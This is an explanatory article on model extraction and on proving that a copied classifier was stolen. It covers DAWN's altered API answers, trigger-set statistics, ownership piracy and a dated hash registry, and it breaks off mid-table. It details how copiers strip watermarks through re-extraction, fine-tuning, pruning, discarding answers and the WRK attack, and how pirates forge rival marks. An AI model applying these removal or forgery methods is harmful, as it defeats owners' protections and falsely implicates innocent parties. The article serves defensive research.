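# Proving who owns a stolen AI model: resistance to ownership piracy, linking a copy to an API account, and resistance to collusion

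## What an ownership claim over a copied model has to establish

Model extraction means training a new machine-learning model on the answers of an existing one. Companies that sell machine learning often keep the model on their own servers and give customers an API, an interface that takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns the model's answer. They usually charge by the query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to this arrangement, in which customers never see the model's parameters but can collect as many answers as they can afford. A model trained on enough of these inputs and answers, called the surrogate, behaves much like the original. When both are language models, the practice is called distillation.

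An owner who suspects that a rival's product is a surrogate has to prove it to someone with no reason to take the owner's word. The usual list of requirements for such a proof comes from *DAWN: Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019).

### Copying through an API

The copier picks a batch of inputs, sends them to the API, stores the answers and trains a surrogate model on them. Some methods then use the half-trained surrogate to design more informative inputs for the next batch. Szyller and colleagues ran one attack of each kind. In the simpler attack, KnockOff, they sent 100,000 ordinary photographs to a classifier that sorts pictures into 256 categories. The original classified 74.6% of test pictures correctly and the surrogate 72.7%. The other attack, PRADA, suits a copier with hardly any real data. It started from ten real images per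 class and generated the rest. Against a traffic-sign classifier with 91.5% accuracy, it produced a surrogate with 61% accuracy. Copiers mainly lack relevant data, and part of the case for DAWN rests on this.

The scale is now much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same post calls distillation a legitimate method, since laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that names six companies and describes requests routed through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies.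 How much this copying contributed to the Chinese models is disputed, and the Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* reports that many experts find the American companies' claims overblown.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind these accusations. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. When OpenAI linked a similar campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, it "did not offer hard evidence", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The accuser keeps the server logs, which can show who sent the queries but not what anyone later did with the answers. A watermark would put the evidence in the suspect's own model,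 where a third party can test for it.

Knowing the account still matters because an owner who can prove only that a model is a copy may have nobody to sue. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) calls distillation "not obviously illegal" in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author, so it does not cover a model's answers, and trade-secret law is hard to apply because a public API gives those answers to any customer. The most direct tool is contract, since the large providers' terms forbid customers to train competing systems on the outputs. But those terms bind the customer who accepted them, and a company that bought the outputs from a data broker may have broken no contract.

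### Watermark, fingerprint, commitment

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) marked a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including "automobile" and "ship". They took 100 abstract images that show none of the ten things, assigned each a random class, and trained the network on these along with the normal photographs. A large network has far more parameters than its task needs, so it can memorise a hundred arbitrary exceptions with almost no loss of accuracy. The marked classifier gave the assigned class for all 100 abstract images and scored 93.8% on ordinary test photographs, against 93.4% for an unmarked one. The unmarked classifier gave the assigned class for 7 of the 100 abstract images, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give.

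The planted behaviour is the watermark, and the 100 images with their chosen wrong labels are the trigger set. To test a suspect's model, one sends it these images and calculates the watermark accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match the chosen labels.

The owner can fingerprint a finished classifier without changing it, by searching for inputs on which it behaves unlike other models. One such input might be a photograph of a ship with imperceptible changes to the pixels, which this classifier labels "truck" and independently trained ones still label "ship". *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats watermarks and fingerprints as variants of one procedure, because in both the evidence is a trigger set and the test is to run the suspect's model on it. Fingerprinting does not reduce the model's accuracy. It also works on models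 already in circulation, which can no longer be watermarked, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out. Its weakness is that anybody who holds the parameters can run the same search and claim the result as their own, as *iSeal* (2025) objects. *iSeal*, however, uses "fingerprint" for a secret mark that the owner inserts during training, which most other papers would call a watermark.

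Either kind of evidence proves little without a date, because anyone can query a rival's model today, record some odd answers, and present them as a mark planted years ago. An owner can establish the date with a timestamped commitment, which means posting a cryptographic hash of the model and the trigger set on a dated public board. The hash is a short string that reveals nothing useful about either. If the owner posts it in March and hands over the trigger set in October, the recipient can recompute the hash and, if it matches, know that exactly these images and labels existed in March. Adi and colleagues suggested such a board as an implementation detail, and DAWN later made it part of the protocol.

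### Why a mark from training rarely survives extraction

The watermark of Adi and colleagues suits an owner who sells the model itself, since any copy of the file contains the mark. In extraction, the copier instead trains a new network on the original model's answers to inputs the copier chooses, which will almost never include the owner's 100 abstract images. Training on answers to ordinary photographs doesn't teach the new network to label a particular abstract image as an automobile.

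Szyller and colleagues measured how much of a watermark is lost when a model is extracted. They took a ten-class model that gave the chosen wrong answer on 100% of a trigger set, and used 100,000 new photographs to extract a surrogate from it. The surrogate's watermark accuracy was 11.9%, close to guessing, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 88.4% to 84.9%. Later designers have tried to tie the watermark more closely to the model's normal task so that extraction copies both. *DeepTracer* (2025), one such attempt, accepts a claim if the suspect's model gives the chosen label on at least 20% of the marked samples, so a claim can succeed even after most of the watermark is lost.

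DAWN puts the watermark in the API's answers instead of adding it during the model's training. The API answers less than half a percent of queries incorrectly, and a copier who trains on all the answers unknowingly builds the watermark into the copy. The September 2026 advisory also recommends subtly altering answers, but only for suspected distillers, and to make the copy less useful rather than to prove anything later.

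The measurement above is also evidence against DAWN, because the model that lost its mark was itself a surrogate that DAWN had marked. A thief who extracts twice can therefore remove the watermark. Szyller and colleagues concede this for a thief with unlimited natural data. They reply that thieves with little data ruin the model in the process, which their PRADA experiments support, and that data is scarce in fields such as medical imaging. Their reply seems fair for medical images but much less so for everyday photographs.

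### The parties to a dispute

Four roles recur in this literature, though papers name them differently. The owner trained the original model and serves it. The suspect offers the model that the owner believes is a copy. An account holder is a registered customer of the owner's API, and one person may hold many accounts. The judge is a third party who examines the evidence and decides. Szyller and colleagues use the terms victim and adversary, Liu and colleagues use accuser and suspect, and *CHIP* (2025) uses plaintiff, defendant and an authority such as a court.

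DAWN's threat model treats the account holder and the suspect as the same party, an adversary who queries the API and then trains the surrogate. In practice they can be different parties, as in Tiwari's data broker case. Tracing a watermark to an account then identifies only who queried the API, and the owner still has to show how the answers reached the suspect.

The judge needs only API access to the suspect's model, and the suspect need not know that a test is under way. Because the test requires this access, it cannot catch a copier who never offers the surrogate to anyone else. Szyller and colleagues exclude that case, arguing that a copy on sale does the owner the most damage. The owner must also trust the judge to run the test honestly and to keep the trigger set secret, because a thief who learns the trigger set can retrain the model until the wrong answers disappear.

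### DAWN's seven requirements

Szyller and colleagues give four requirements for the watermark, W1 to W4, and three more, X1 to X3, for the system around it. In plain words:

- W1, unremovability: the thief cannot get rid of the watermark without making the surrogate too inaccurate to use.
- W2, reliability: when the test comes out positive, the model really is a surrogate, with high confidence. Nobody can construct a watermark that tests positive on a model that is not one.
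- W3, non-ownership piracy: nobody can produce a second watermark for a model the owner has already marked and so cast doubt on who owns it.
- W4, linkability: a watermark that tests positive points to the particular account whose queries trained the surrogate.
- X1, utility: the deliberate wrong answers are rare enough that honest customers get practically the same service.
- X2, indistinguishability: the copier cannot tell the deliberate wrong answers from the model's normal ones. This rests partly on an assumption that the copier has no prior expectation about the answers and takes whatever comes back as correct.
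- X3, collusion resistance: W1, W4 and X2 still hold when the copier spreads the extraction over several accounts.

The name of W3 is easy to misread. The "non-" negates the whole phrase "ownership piracy", which is the attack, so W3 requires the absence of ownership piracy. An ownership pirate may already have a copy of the model and wants to be recognised as its owner. *LiteGuard* (2026), a paper on fingerprints, instead uses the everyday sense of piracy, unauthorised copying, when it refers to a "pirated copy".

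Szyller and colleagues credit W1 to W3 to Adi and colleagues and present W4 as their own addition, but W1 to W3 do not exactly match the 2018 paper's formal requirements. Unremovability appears there under the same name. Reliability includes what Adi and colleagues call non-trivial ownership, meaning that an attacker who knows the method still cannot prepare a key in advance that claims models the attacker has never seen. DAWN does not separately list their requirement of unforgeability, which means that someone who has only the public commitment cannot use it to pass as the owner. Resistance to ownership piracy (W3) was not one of their formal requirements. Adi and colleagues mention it as a property of practical interest but leave it out of their theoretical construction and test it only by experiment, so it lacks the proof that supports the other two borrowed requirements.

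### Four different wrongs

The requirements are easier to understand alongside the injustices they are meant to prevent. These injustices differ in who lies and who is harmed, and a scheme can protect well against one while offering no protection against another.

| Wrong | Who lies | Who is harmed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief escapes | The suspect, who denies having copied | The owner | W1, supported by X2 |
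| A thief claims the owner's model | The thief, who presents a rival watermark | The owner | W3 |
| An accuser claims an independent model | The accuser, who poses as a robbed owner | The developer who trained the model honestly | W2 |
| An innocent account takes the blame | The real copier, or an owner who names the wrong account; nobody, if the match is a coincidence | The innocent customer | W4, and X3 where several accounts took part |

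Both middle rows involve a fraudulent claim of ownership. Liu and colleagues distinguish them by when the liar prepares the evidence. A thief needs the owner's model to forge a rival watermark, so an owner who posted a commitment before releasing the model has the earlier date, and a judge can settle the dispute by comparing dates. A false accuser registers evidence before the victim's model exists, hoping it will match later models, and therefore has the earlier date. *SWAP* (2025), which covers watermarks for the learned prompts that adapt an image model, similarly describes a developer who pre-registers a watermark to claim other people's independent work.

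Protecting the owner in the top row also tends to put the honest developer at risk. The judge must choose the watermark accuracy required to accept a claim. A high threshold lets a thief escape by damaging the watermark slightly, while a low one lets an unrelated model qualify by accident or because someone arranged the match. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and found that most of the field had worked on catching thieves and given little thought to dishonest accusers.

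The bottom row depends more on the owner's honesty than the wording of W4 suggests. DAWN's judge makes five checks before reaching a verdict, covering the hashes, the dates and the two models' answers, but none of them tests whether the named account sent the queries in its trigger set.

X3 has no row of its own because it is a condition on other requirements. A watermark that a single thief can remove, or that cannot identify a single account, fails X3 even without collusion. Oddly, the definition leaves out W2, although collusion affects it too. Spreading the queries over many accounts leaves each with a smaller trigger set, which an innocent model is more likely to match by luck. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that, to keep the same reliability, the owner must raise the share of wrong answers in proportion to the number of colluding accounts, which also gives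 every honest customer more wrong answers.

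## How altered API answers mark a copy, and how the mark is tested

DAWN is software that runs between the customers and the model. For each query, it decides whether to alter the answer and, if so, what to return instead. It cannot distinguish a copier from an honest customer, so it gives every customer the same small share of wrong answers.

### Choosing and altering the answers

DAWN makes both decisions from one calculation. It takes the input, such as a photograph represented as a row of numbers, and computes its HMAC using the protected model's secret key. HMAC is a keyed hash function that produces 256 random-looking bits. The same input and key always give the same bits, but nobody can predict them without the key. Szyller and colleagues read the first 128 bits as a whole number. DAWN alters the answer if this number is smaller than r_w × 2¹²⁸, where r_w is the share of answers the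 owner wants to alter. With r_w at 0.00027, DAWN alters the answers to about 27 queries in every 100,000.

With the hash, a photograph gets the same answer every time, whichever account sends it. A biased coin toss for each query would alter the same share of answers, but a copier could then send a photograph several times and spot the answer that differs. The key must stay secret because a copier who could compute the hash would know which answers to discard.

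The other 128 bits determine the wrong answer. A classifier usually returns a list of probabilities, which might begin with kayak 0.81, canoe 0.12 and speedboat 0.04. DAWN uses the 128 bits as a key to shuffle these numbers among the classes, so the customer might see canoe 0.81, speedboat 0.12 and kayak 0.04. The altered list still adds up to one and has the model's usual spread, so it looks like any other answer. The method works on any classifier, and the owner doesn't have to design wrong answers for it. Since each input has its own shuffle, a copier who learned that an answer was false still couldn't recover the true one. With hundreds of classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero, so DAWN shuffles only the largest. A 128-bit key is enough to shuffle up to 34 of them.

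A random shuffle sometimes leaves the top class unchanged. Such an answer is useless as evidence, so the judge checks that the owner's unaltered model disagrees with every label in the trigger set.

The hash could also let a copier detect altered answers, because changing a single pixel produces an unrelated hash. The copier could send each photograph along with ten slightly noisy versions, and drop that photograph if ten answers are "kayak" and one is "canoe". DAWN counters this with a mapping function that replaces the input with a coarse summary before hashing. The function takes the activations in a middle layer of the owner's model and records only whether each one is above or below its median on the owner's training data. Near-identical photographs mostly produce the same summary, and therefore the same hash, decision and shuffle.

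Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping on 10,000 handwritten digits, 121 of them with altered answers, and sent ten noisy versions of each. With moderate noise, at least 85% of the altered digits kept a consistent answer. With the strongest noise, 74% did, and about half of the failures occurred because the noise changed the model's own prediction. Digits are an easy case, and this was the mapping's only test. In all the extraction experiments described below, they left the mapping out and hashed the raw input. The mapping can also harm honest customers, since someone whose fixed camera sends almost the same picture all day may get the same wrong answer all day.

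### The judge's test

The owner stores each account's altered inputs and their wrong labels as that account's trigger set, and registers a commitment to it. In a dispute, the judge sends the trigger set to the suspect's model and calculates the share of answers that differ from the wrong labels. The claim passes if this share is below e, the tolerated error rate. With 27 items and e = 0.5, the judge accepts up to 13 mismatches.

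An innocent model could also pass by luck. To calculate how likely that is, Szyller and colleagues assume that an innocent model with m classes agrees with any given wrong label with probability 1/m. For a trigger set of n items the chance of a pass is then

P = Σ C(n, i) × ((m − 1)/m)^i × (1/m)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to ⌊e × n⌋.

Here i is the number of mismatches, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which items mismatch. The product of the other two factors is the probability that those items mismatch and all the others match.

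For the classifier that sorts photographs into the 256 categories of Caltech-256, the owner wants the overall chance of a false match to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. The API has a million accounts, each with its own trigger set, and the owner wants to be able to try every set on the suspect's model. A million tests make a false match a million times more likely, so the chance of one in each test must stay below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶.

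With 27 items, passing requires at least 14 matches. The chance that 14 particular items all match is 256⁻¹⁴, about 1.9 × 10⁻³⁴. There are about 20 million ways to choose 14 items out of 27, so the total chance is roughly 4 × 10⁻²⁷, well below the limit. With 25 items, the total would be about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵, which is above the limit.

The owner must also decide how often to alter an answer. The KnockOff attack uses 100,000 queries, so the owner needs to alter 27 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.027%. Szyller and colleagues print this ratio upside down, as r_w = N/|T|, where N is the number of queries and |T| is the number of trigger items, but the figures in their table follow |T|/N.

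Classifiers with fewer classes need larger trigger sets, because chance matches are more common. The table lists 47 items for 43 classes and 109 items for ten. The highest rate of altered answers is 0.426%, for a classifier of handwritten digits that a copier can extract with only 25,600 queries.

These figures are a little optimistic. The 27 is an average, because the hash works like an independent draw for each query. A copier who sends 100,000 queries has almost an even chance of receiving fewer than 27 altered answers. The Caltech experiment seems to have had 31, since all the watermark accuracies Szyller and colleagues report for it are multiples of 1/31. An owner who wants the full 2⁻⁶⁴ against nearly every copier has to alter more answers than the table lists.

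The assumption of 1/m is a more serious problem. DAWN shuffles only the largest probabilities, so the wrong label is often the model's second or third choice. For a blurry kayak that may well be "canoe", which an independently trained model could easily answer too. The original Caltech classifier is also wrong on about a quarter of its test pictures, and on such a picture the shuffle can put the correct class on top. If an innocent model agreed with each label one time in four instead of one time in 256, it would pass the 27-item test about one time in 400. One in four is probably too pessimistic for most photographs, but the 2⁻⁶⁴ figure holds only if the wrong labels are arbitrary.

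The test takes little compute. Szyller and colleagues put the time at a quarter of a second for one Caltech trigger set and seven hours for 100,000 sets on a single graphics processor. The judge can shorten this by first trying five items from each set and running the full test only where those match.

The copier still has the photographs it sent to the API, so it could recognise them during the test and give different answers. Looking for an exact match among 100,000 photographs takes about 44 milliseconds. The judge can add noise to the images so that the copier has to search for the nearest match instead, which took over seven seconds per query in the slowest case. But the noise also weakens the evidence. At a noise level that all six surrogates withstood, the Caltech surrogate's watermark accuracy fell from 93.5% to 51.6%, barely enough to pass. The search took seven seconds because it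 compared the query with every stored photograph. Approximate search methods are much faster, so this defence looks weak today.

### What the surrogates learned

A copier's network memorises the altered answers because it has spare capacity, which is also why Adi and colleagues' classifier memorised its abstract images. Szyller and colleagues checked this on six classifiers, three attacked with PRADA and three with KnockOff. They set e to 0.5, so a claim needed a watermark accuracy above 50%.

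| Attack | Classifier | Classes | Surrogate's accuracy without DAWN | Surrogate's accuracy with DAWN | Watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Handwritten digits | 10 | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | Traffic signs, small network | 43 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| PRADA | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), small network | 10 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| KnockOff | Traffic signs, large network | 43 | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
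| KnockOff | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), large network | 10 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| KnockOff | Caltech-256 | 256 | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

All six surrogates pass. Szyller and colleagues give the large traffic-sign surrogate 100% here and 72.5% in two later tables, so its figure is uncertain, but either value is enough to pass. In five of the six cases, the altered answers barely changed the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a copier would have no reason to suspect them.

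The digit surrogate is the exception. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 79%, which Szyller and colleagues mention but don't explain. It received the largest share of altered answers, but that was still only about one in 235, and the equally small traffic-sign network lost no accuracy. Its trigger set also probably had only 13 items instead of the 109 the design calls for, because the watermark accuracies reported for it in later tests (92.3%, 61.5%, 53.8%, 30.8% and 7.7%) are all multiples of 1/13. A ten-class model that wasn't copied would pass a 13-item test about once in 10,000 attempts, far more often than the promised rate of 2⁻⁶⁴.

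Szyller and colleagues tested whether a copier could avoid memorising the wrong answers by training with regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from learning odd exceptions. They gave the copier the owner's training images, with correct answers for all but 250. The large ResNet-34 networks kept most of the mark, but the small CIFAR-10 network did not. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the small network's watermark accuracy from 92% to 25% and its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79% to 77%.

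Szyller and colleagues reply that the owner can raise e to 0.8 in such cases and that, with 250 trigger items, the test stays reliable. This is true for 256 classes, but for ten classes their own formula gives an innocent model about a 1.7 in a million chance of passing, so with a million such trigger sets, at least one would probably match it. They also reply, more convincingly, that a copier has to know how much regularisation to apply and when to stop training. Finding out requires correctly labelled test pictures, which copiers tend to lack.

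Picking out the altered answers before training a copy worked no better than chance. Szyller and colleagues tried a published method that trains a network on all the answers and looks for a cluster of unusual activations. It flagged 27% of the altered answers and 26% of the normal ones.

### Getting rid of DAWN's mark

A second extraction with new photographs removes the mark, as with the ten-class model whose watermark accuracy dropped from 100% to 11.9%.

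Fine-tuning has the same effect. The copier continues training the surrogate on the surrogate's own answers to 100,000 fresh photographs. The large traffic-sign surrogate lost half a percentage point of accuracy, and its watermark accuracy ended at 7.8%. Fine-tuning and a second extraction both need plenty of natural images. When the copier had only PRADA's handful of real digits, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 71% to 64% with fine-tuning and to 49% with a second extraction.

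Whether a mark counts as removed depends partly on e. After fine-tuning, the Caltech surrogate still gave the wrong label for 22.6% of its trigger set, apparently 7 items out of 31. It therefore fails at e = 0.5, which requires half the items to match. Under the same formula, though, an innocent model would match seven or more of 31 items only about 3 times in 100 billion. With a million accounts to try, the chance of a false match is around 3 in 100,000. That is far higher than 2⁻⁶⁴, and the estimate depends on the doubtful 1/m. Still, when there are many classes, an owner who requires half the items to match discards a good deal of evidence.

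Pruning, which here means setting randomly chosen weights to zero, is supposed to ruin the surrogate along with the mark. It did so in five of the six surrogates. In the sixth, the large traffic-sign network, zeroing half the weights cut watermark accuracy to 33%, below the threshold, but left the surrogate's accuracy at 97.4%. Szyller and colleagues report these numbers but do not discuss them.

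The copier can also discard some of the answers. Throwing away 60% of them at random removes about 60% of the altered ones too, and watermark accuracy falls to roughly 40%. To get an equally good surrogate, the copier then has to send two and a half times as many queries. Szyller and colleagues accept that this works but call it unrealistic, again because data is scarce, and because copiers want to send few queries. But a copier with plenty of everyday photographs would only have to pay for more queries.

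All these are results from 2019 to 2021 on image classifiers with at most about 21 million parameters.

### Marks that extraction carries along

The alternative is to train a mark into the original model so that a copier cannot learn the task without also learning the mark. Ordinary customers then get no deliberately false answers, but every copy carries the same mark, so it cannot identify the API account used to make the copy.

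Ordinary trigger sets still don't carry over to extracted copies. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested 50-item trigger sets on four datasets, in conventional neural networks and in classifiers that represent data as very long vectors. In every extracted copy, the number of trigger items that matched fell to chance level.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a remedy called entangled watermarks. During training, an extra loss term makes the network's internal representations of the trigger images more like those of ordinary images. The same neurons then handle both, so a copier who reproduces the network's behaviour on ordinary images also reproduces much of its behaviour on the triggers.

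*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) turns this idea into a measurement. It compares the internal representations of trigger images and ordinary images at each layer, using cosine similarity, and takes the lowest value. For a simple linear model, the paper proves that extraction cannot reproduce the mark if the two kinds of data are orthogonal (have zero similarity). This fits the failure of the very-long-vector classifiers, whose triggers were almost orthogonal to normal data.

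*DeepTracer*, from the same conference, builds the overlap into the trigger images. The owner groups the classes of the normal task into four clusters and picks the most typical class from each. Each trigger image is a composite of four shrunken pictures, one from each of these classes. All the composites get the same label, the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for them. During training, an additional term draws images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The owner then runs a practice extraction and keeps only composites that work on the original and on the practice copy but fail on an unmarked model. The 2,000 that work best become the trigger set.

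Ablation tests, which left out one component at a time, suggest that most of the benefit comes from the composites. With an ordinary training objective, 82% of the composites still worked on a stolen CIFAR-10 model. The additional term raised this to 95%, and the selection raised it to 99%.

*DeepTracer* reports tests against three extraction attacks on three datasets, with the copier seeing either full probabilities or only the top label. The copies' watermark accuracy, the share of the trigger set for which they gave the planted label, ranged from 31.5% to 100%. This was always above the 20% that *DeepTracer* requires, and unmarked models scored zero. Many of the copies were too inaccurate to be of much use. On a 100-class task where the original had 51% accuracy, the best copy reached 34% and the worst under 4%. The CIFAR-10 copies made with KnockOff are stronger evidence because they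 had 76% and 67% accuracy, against 86% for the original, and watermark accuracies of 99% and 75%.

*DeepTracer*'s 20% threshold comes from trials with marked and unmarked models rather than a formula like DAWN's, so its reliability depends on how representative those trials were. DAWN gives every trigger item its own pseudo-random label, which makes lucky matches more or less independent, but *DeepTracer* assigns one label to all 2,000 composites. An innocent model that happened to place such composites in that class would match many of them at once. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the mutual information between two models, roughly how much one reveals about the other, and proves guarantees for the threshold it sets on that measure.

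Published comparisons of these marks disagree badly. Xiao and colleagues found that entangled watermarks survived extraction almost completely, at over 99% on CIFAR-10, but in *DeepTracer*'s tables the same method scores anywhere from 0 to 80% on stolen models. The two papers use different networks and mostly different attacks, but *DeepTracer*'s reproduction of the method may also have gone wrong. On CIFAR-10, its marked original gave the planted label for only 19% of the triggers, while one of the copies gave it for 80%. A copy is unlikely to inherit a mark that the original barely has, so *DeepTracer*'s scores are weak evidence about entangled watermarks.

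Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, make the practice extraction part of the training. They keep a simulated stolen copy alongside the original model. After each step in which the copy is trained on the original's answers, they measure how well it has picked up the mark and adjust the original's parameters so that the mark transfers better. This requires calculating how a change in the original would have changed what the copy learned. The extra training takes only one or two passes over the data, but it must start from a normally trained model. When it started from random parameters, the CIFAR-10 classifier got stuck at 36% accuracy.

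### Removal after extraction

After extraction, the copier has the surrogate's parameters and can keep training it. Xiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests of this stage used removal attacks that were too weak. Their attack, WRK, exploits how most of these marks are made. The owner takes an ordinary image, adds a pattern or combines it with another image, and gives the result a new label. The network must therefore switch labels somewhere between the ordinary image and the modified one. WRK makes large changes to a small set of ordinary images, in directions that confuse the network, without searching for the owner's pattern. It assigns random labels to the results and fine-tunes the network on them together with clean images. It also resets the final layer and pushes it away from its old values.

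With 5% of the normal training data, WRK reduced an entangled watermark on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 8.8% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point. It reduced three other marks to 10% or less. None of the eight older removal methods defeated all four marks, though several removed an individual mark more thoroughly than WRK did. These figures are for marked originals, and Xiao and colleagues give the results for extracted copies in an appendix. They did not test *DeepTracer*, whose relabelled composites are close to what WRK was designed for.

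Their replacement, the class-feature watermark, uses no modified images. For CIFAR-10, the owner collects 250 pictures of things outside the classifier's task, from several unrelated classes, and gives them all the same label. No ordinary image has a marked version, so there is no boundary between the two for WRK to disturb. However, the pictures lie outside the normal data, and *DeepTracer* attributes the loss of older marks to this property. Xiao and colleagues add two training terms to compensate. One makes the network's internal representations of these pictures more similar to those of normal data, and the other keeps the pictures' representations close together when extraction distorts the network. Using both terms raised the similarity from 0.19 to 0.75 and the mark's score on an extracted copy from 70% to 94%. The mark's survival seems to depend more on how the network represents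 a picture than on what the picture shows.

After WRK, many of the foreign pictures no longer get their assigned label, but they tend to move together to one particular other label. Xiao and colleagues therefore count both labels, which is an unusual way to score. On five tasks covering images, text and speech, extracted copies scored 81% to 97% before WRK and 65% to 89% after it, against 7% to 15% for unmarked models. The abstract gives 70.15% as the minimum, but one result on a 20-class image task is 64.67%.

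Counting a second label makes the test easier to pass, and how much easier depends on who picks that label and when. Xiao and colleagues say the second label can be predicted from the assigned one. If so, the owner can name it in advance, along with the trigger set. An accuser who may choose it after seeing the suspect's answers will always pick the label that occurs most often, which raises an innocent model's score.

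## Rival watermarks on the same model, and registration as the remedy

A watermark that survives extraction doesn't settle a dispute if the thief can also produce a watermark for the same model. The thief may claim to have owned the model all along and offer a different trigger set that the model also passes. This is ownership piracy, which requirement W3 forbids. Many papers call it an ambiguity attack because it leaves the judge with two valid claims to one model.

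### Three ways to pirate a model

Liu and colleagues, drawing on an earlier survey, list three ways to falsely claim ownership of a model. Pirates can recover the owner's watermark and present it as their own, add a second watermark, or search the finished model for inputs that behave like a watermark.

Recovery works best against marks that rely on one fixed pattern, such as a yellow square that makes the network give the same label to any picture carrying it. Programs that detect malicious backdoors look for this kind of pattern. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) object in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that nothing connects the pattern with the person who planted it, so anyone who finds it can claim it. Szyller and colleagues argue that backdoor detectors would find nothing in a DAWN surrogate, because its trigger inputs carry no added pattern.

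To add a second watermark, the pirate trains the model a little further on a new trigger set. Li and colleagues tried this on two published designs: the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, and a pattern stamped onto ordinary pictures. The pirate had the marked model and 5,000 of the owner's training images. One pass through the data was enough for a face classifier, and ten passes were enough for three others. With the stamped pattern, the pirate's mark then worked every time on all four classifiers, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With the abstract images, the results were:

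| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Owner's watermark accuracy, before and after | Pirate's watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5%, 97.4% | 100%, 48.8% | 93% |
| Faces | 98.4%, 95.4% | 99.8%, 53.3% | 98% |
| Traffic signs | 96.0%, 95.7% | 100%, 98.0% | 98% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 84.7%, 84.0% | 100%, 98.2% | 98% |

A pirate can also find a rival watermark by searching, which requires no training. *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pirate can collect mistakes the classifier already makes. DAWN's Caltech-256 classifier mislabels nearly 1,800 of its 6,904 test pictures. Any 27 of these, paired with the classifier's wrong labels, make a trigger set on which it scores 100%. Under the formula for chance matches, such a score is practically impossible for an innocent model, but the formula assumes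 that the claimant fixed the labels before seeing the model's answers.

### Why the test cannot rank two claimants

The judge's test shows only that a model gives certain labels on a certain trigger set. When the owner and the pirate each bring a trigger set that passes, the judge cannot tell from the test which came first.

Comparing the marks' scores doesn't show who owns the model. In the table above, the pirate's mark is much stronger than the owner's on digits and faces. Adi and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the disputed model to see which mark lasts longer, and reported that the original did. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings and found that the pirate's mark lasted longer on all four classifiers. On three of them, the pirate's mark averaged 82% after fine-tuning, while the original averaged 57%.

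Shao and colleagues blame the "zero-bit" design of these marks, which are either present or absent and carry no other information. Their alternative stores a string of bits in how much weight the model gives each part of a picture. To read the string, the judge sends the model many versions of one trigger picture with different parts masked, and calculates how much each part contributes to the answer. The owner has trained the model so that the signs of these contributions, positive or negative, match a chosen string, while the model still labels the picture correctly.

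Unlike a handful of misclassified photographs, a string can identify the owner, but it has to be hard to rearrange. BlackMarks, an older scheme, reads one bit from the label of each trigger picture, so a pirate can spell any string by reordering the pictures. Even a well-protected string does not show when it was embedded. If a pirate manages to train a second string into the model, the judge again has two claimants and cannot tell whose string came first.

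### DAWN's registry

DAWN breaks the tie by date. The owner posts the model's hash on a dated public board, which could be a blockchain. As customers send queries, the owner adds a hash of each account's trigger set, linked to the hash of the model. Trigger sets grow over time, so the owner can publish several versions for one account, and any one of them is enough for a claim. Szyller and colleagues set four rules:

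- A trigger set is valid only if the claimant published it after the hash of the claimant's own model.
- It can prove that a suspect's model is a copy only if the hash of that model appeared after the claimant's, or never appeared.
- A suspect can refute the accusation only if the hash of the suspect's model is on the board.
- When two parties both claim the original, the one whose model hash appeared first wins.

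To make a claim, the owner tells the judge where to find the suspect's API, and hands over the original model and the trigger set in confidence. The judge then makes five checks, all of which must succeed:

1. Hash the trigger set and find the matching entry on the board.
2. Hash the owner's model and compare the result with the model hash in that entry.
3. Confirm that the model's hash appeared before the trigger set's.
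4. Send the trigger set to the suspect's API and confirm that the share of mismatches is below e.
5. Run the trigger set on the owner's model and confirm that it disagrees with every label.

A suspect who contests the verdict must give the judge the model behind the API. The judge confirms that this model gives the same answers as the API on the trigger set, then hashes it and looks up when the hash was registered. If it was registered before the owner's, the judge accepts the suspect's model as an original. A thief can't substitute an older, unrelated model, because it would not reproduce the surrogate's odd answers.

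The table below applies the rules to a thief who has extracted a surrogate and wants to claim the owner's model as well. To forge a trigger set, the thief has sent many photographs to both models, kept those on which the models disagree, and listed them with the labels the owner's model gives.

| Who registers a model | Owner's claim to the surrogate | Thief's claim to the owner's model |
|---|---|---|
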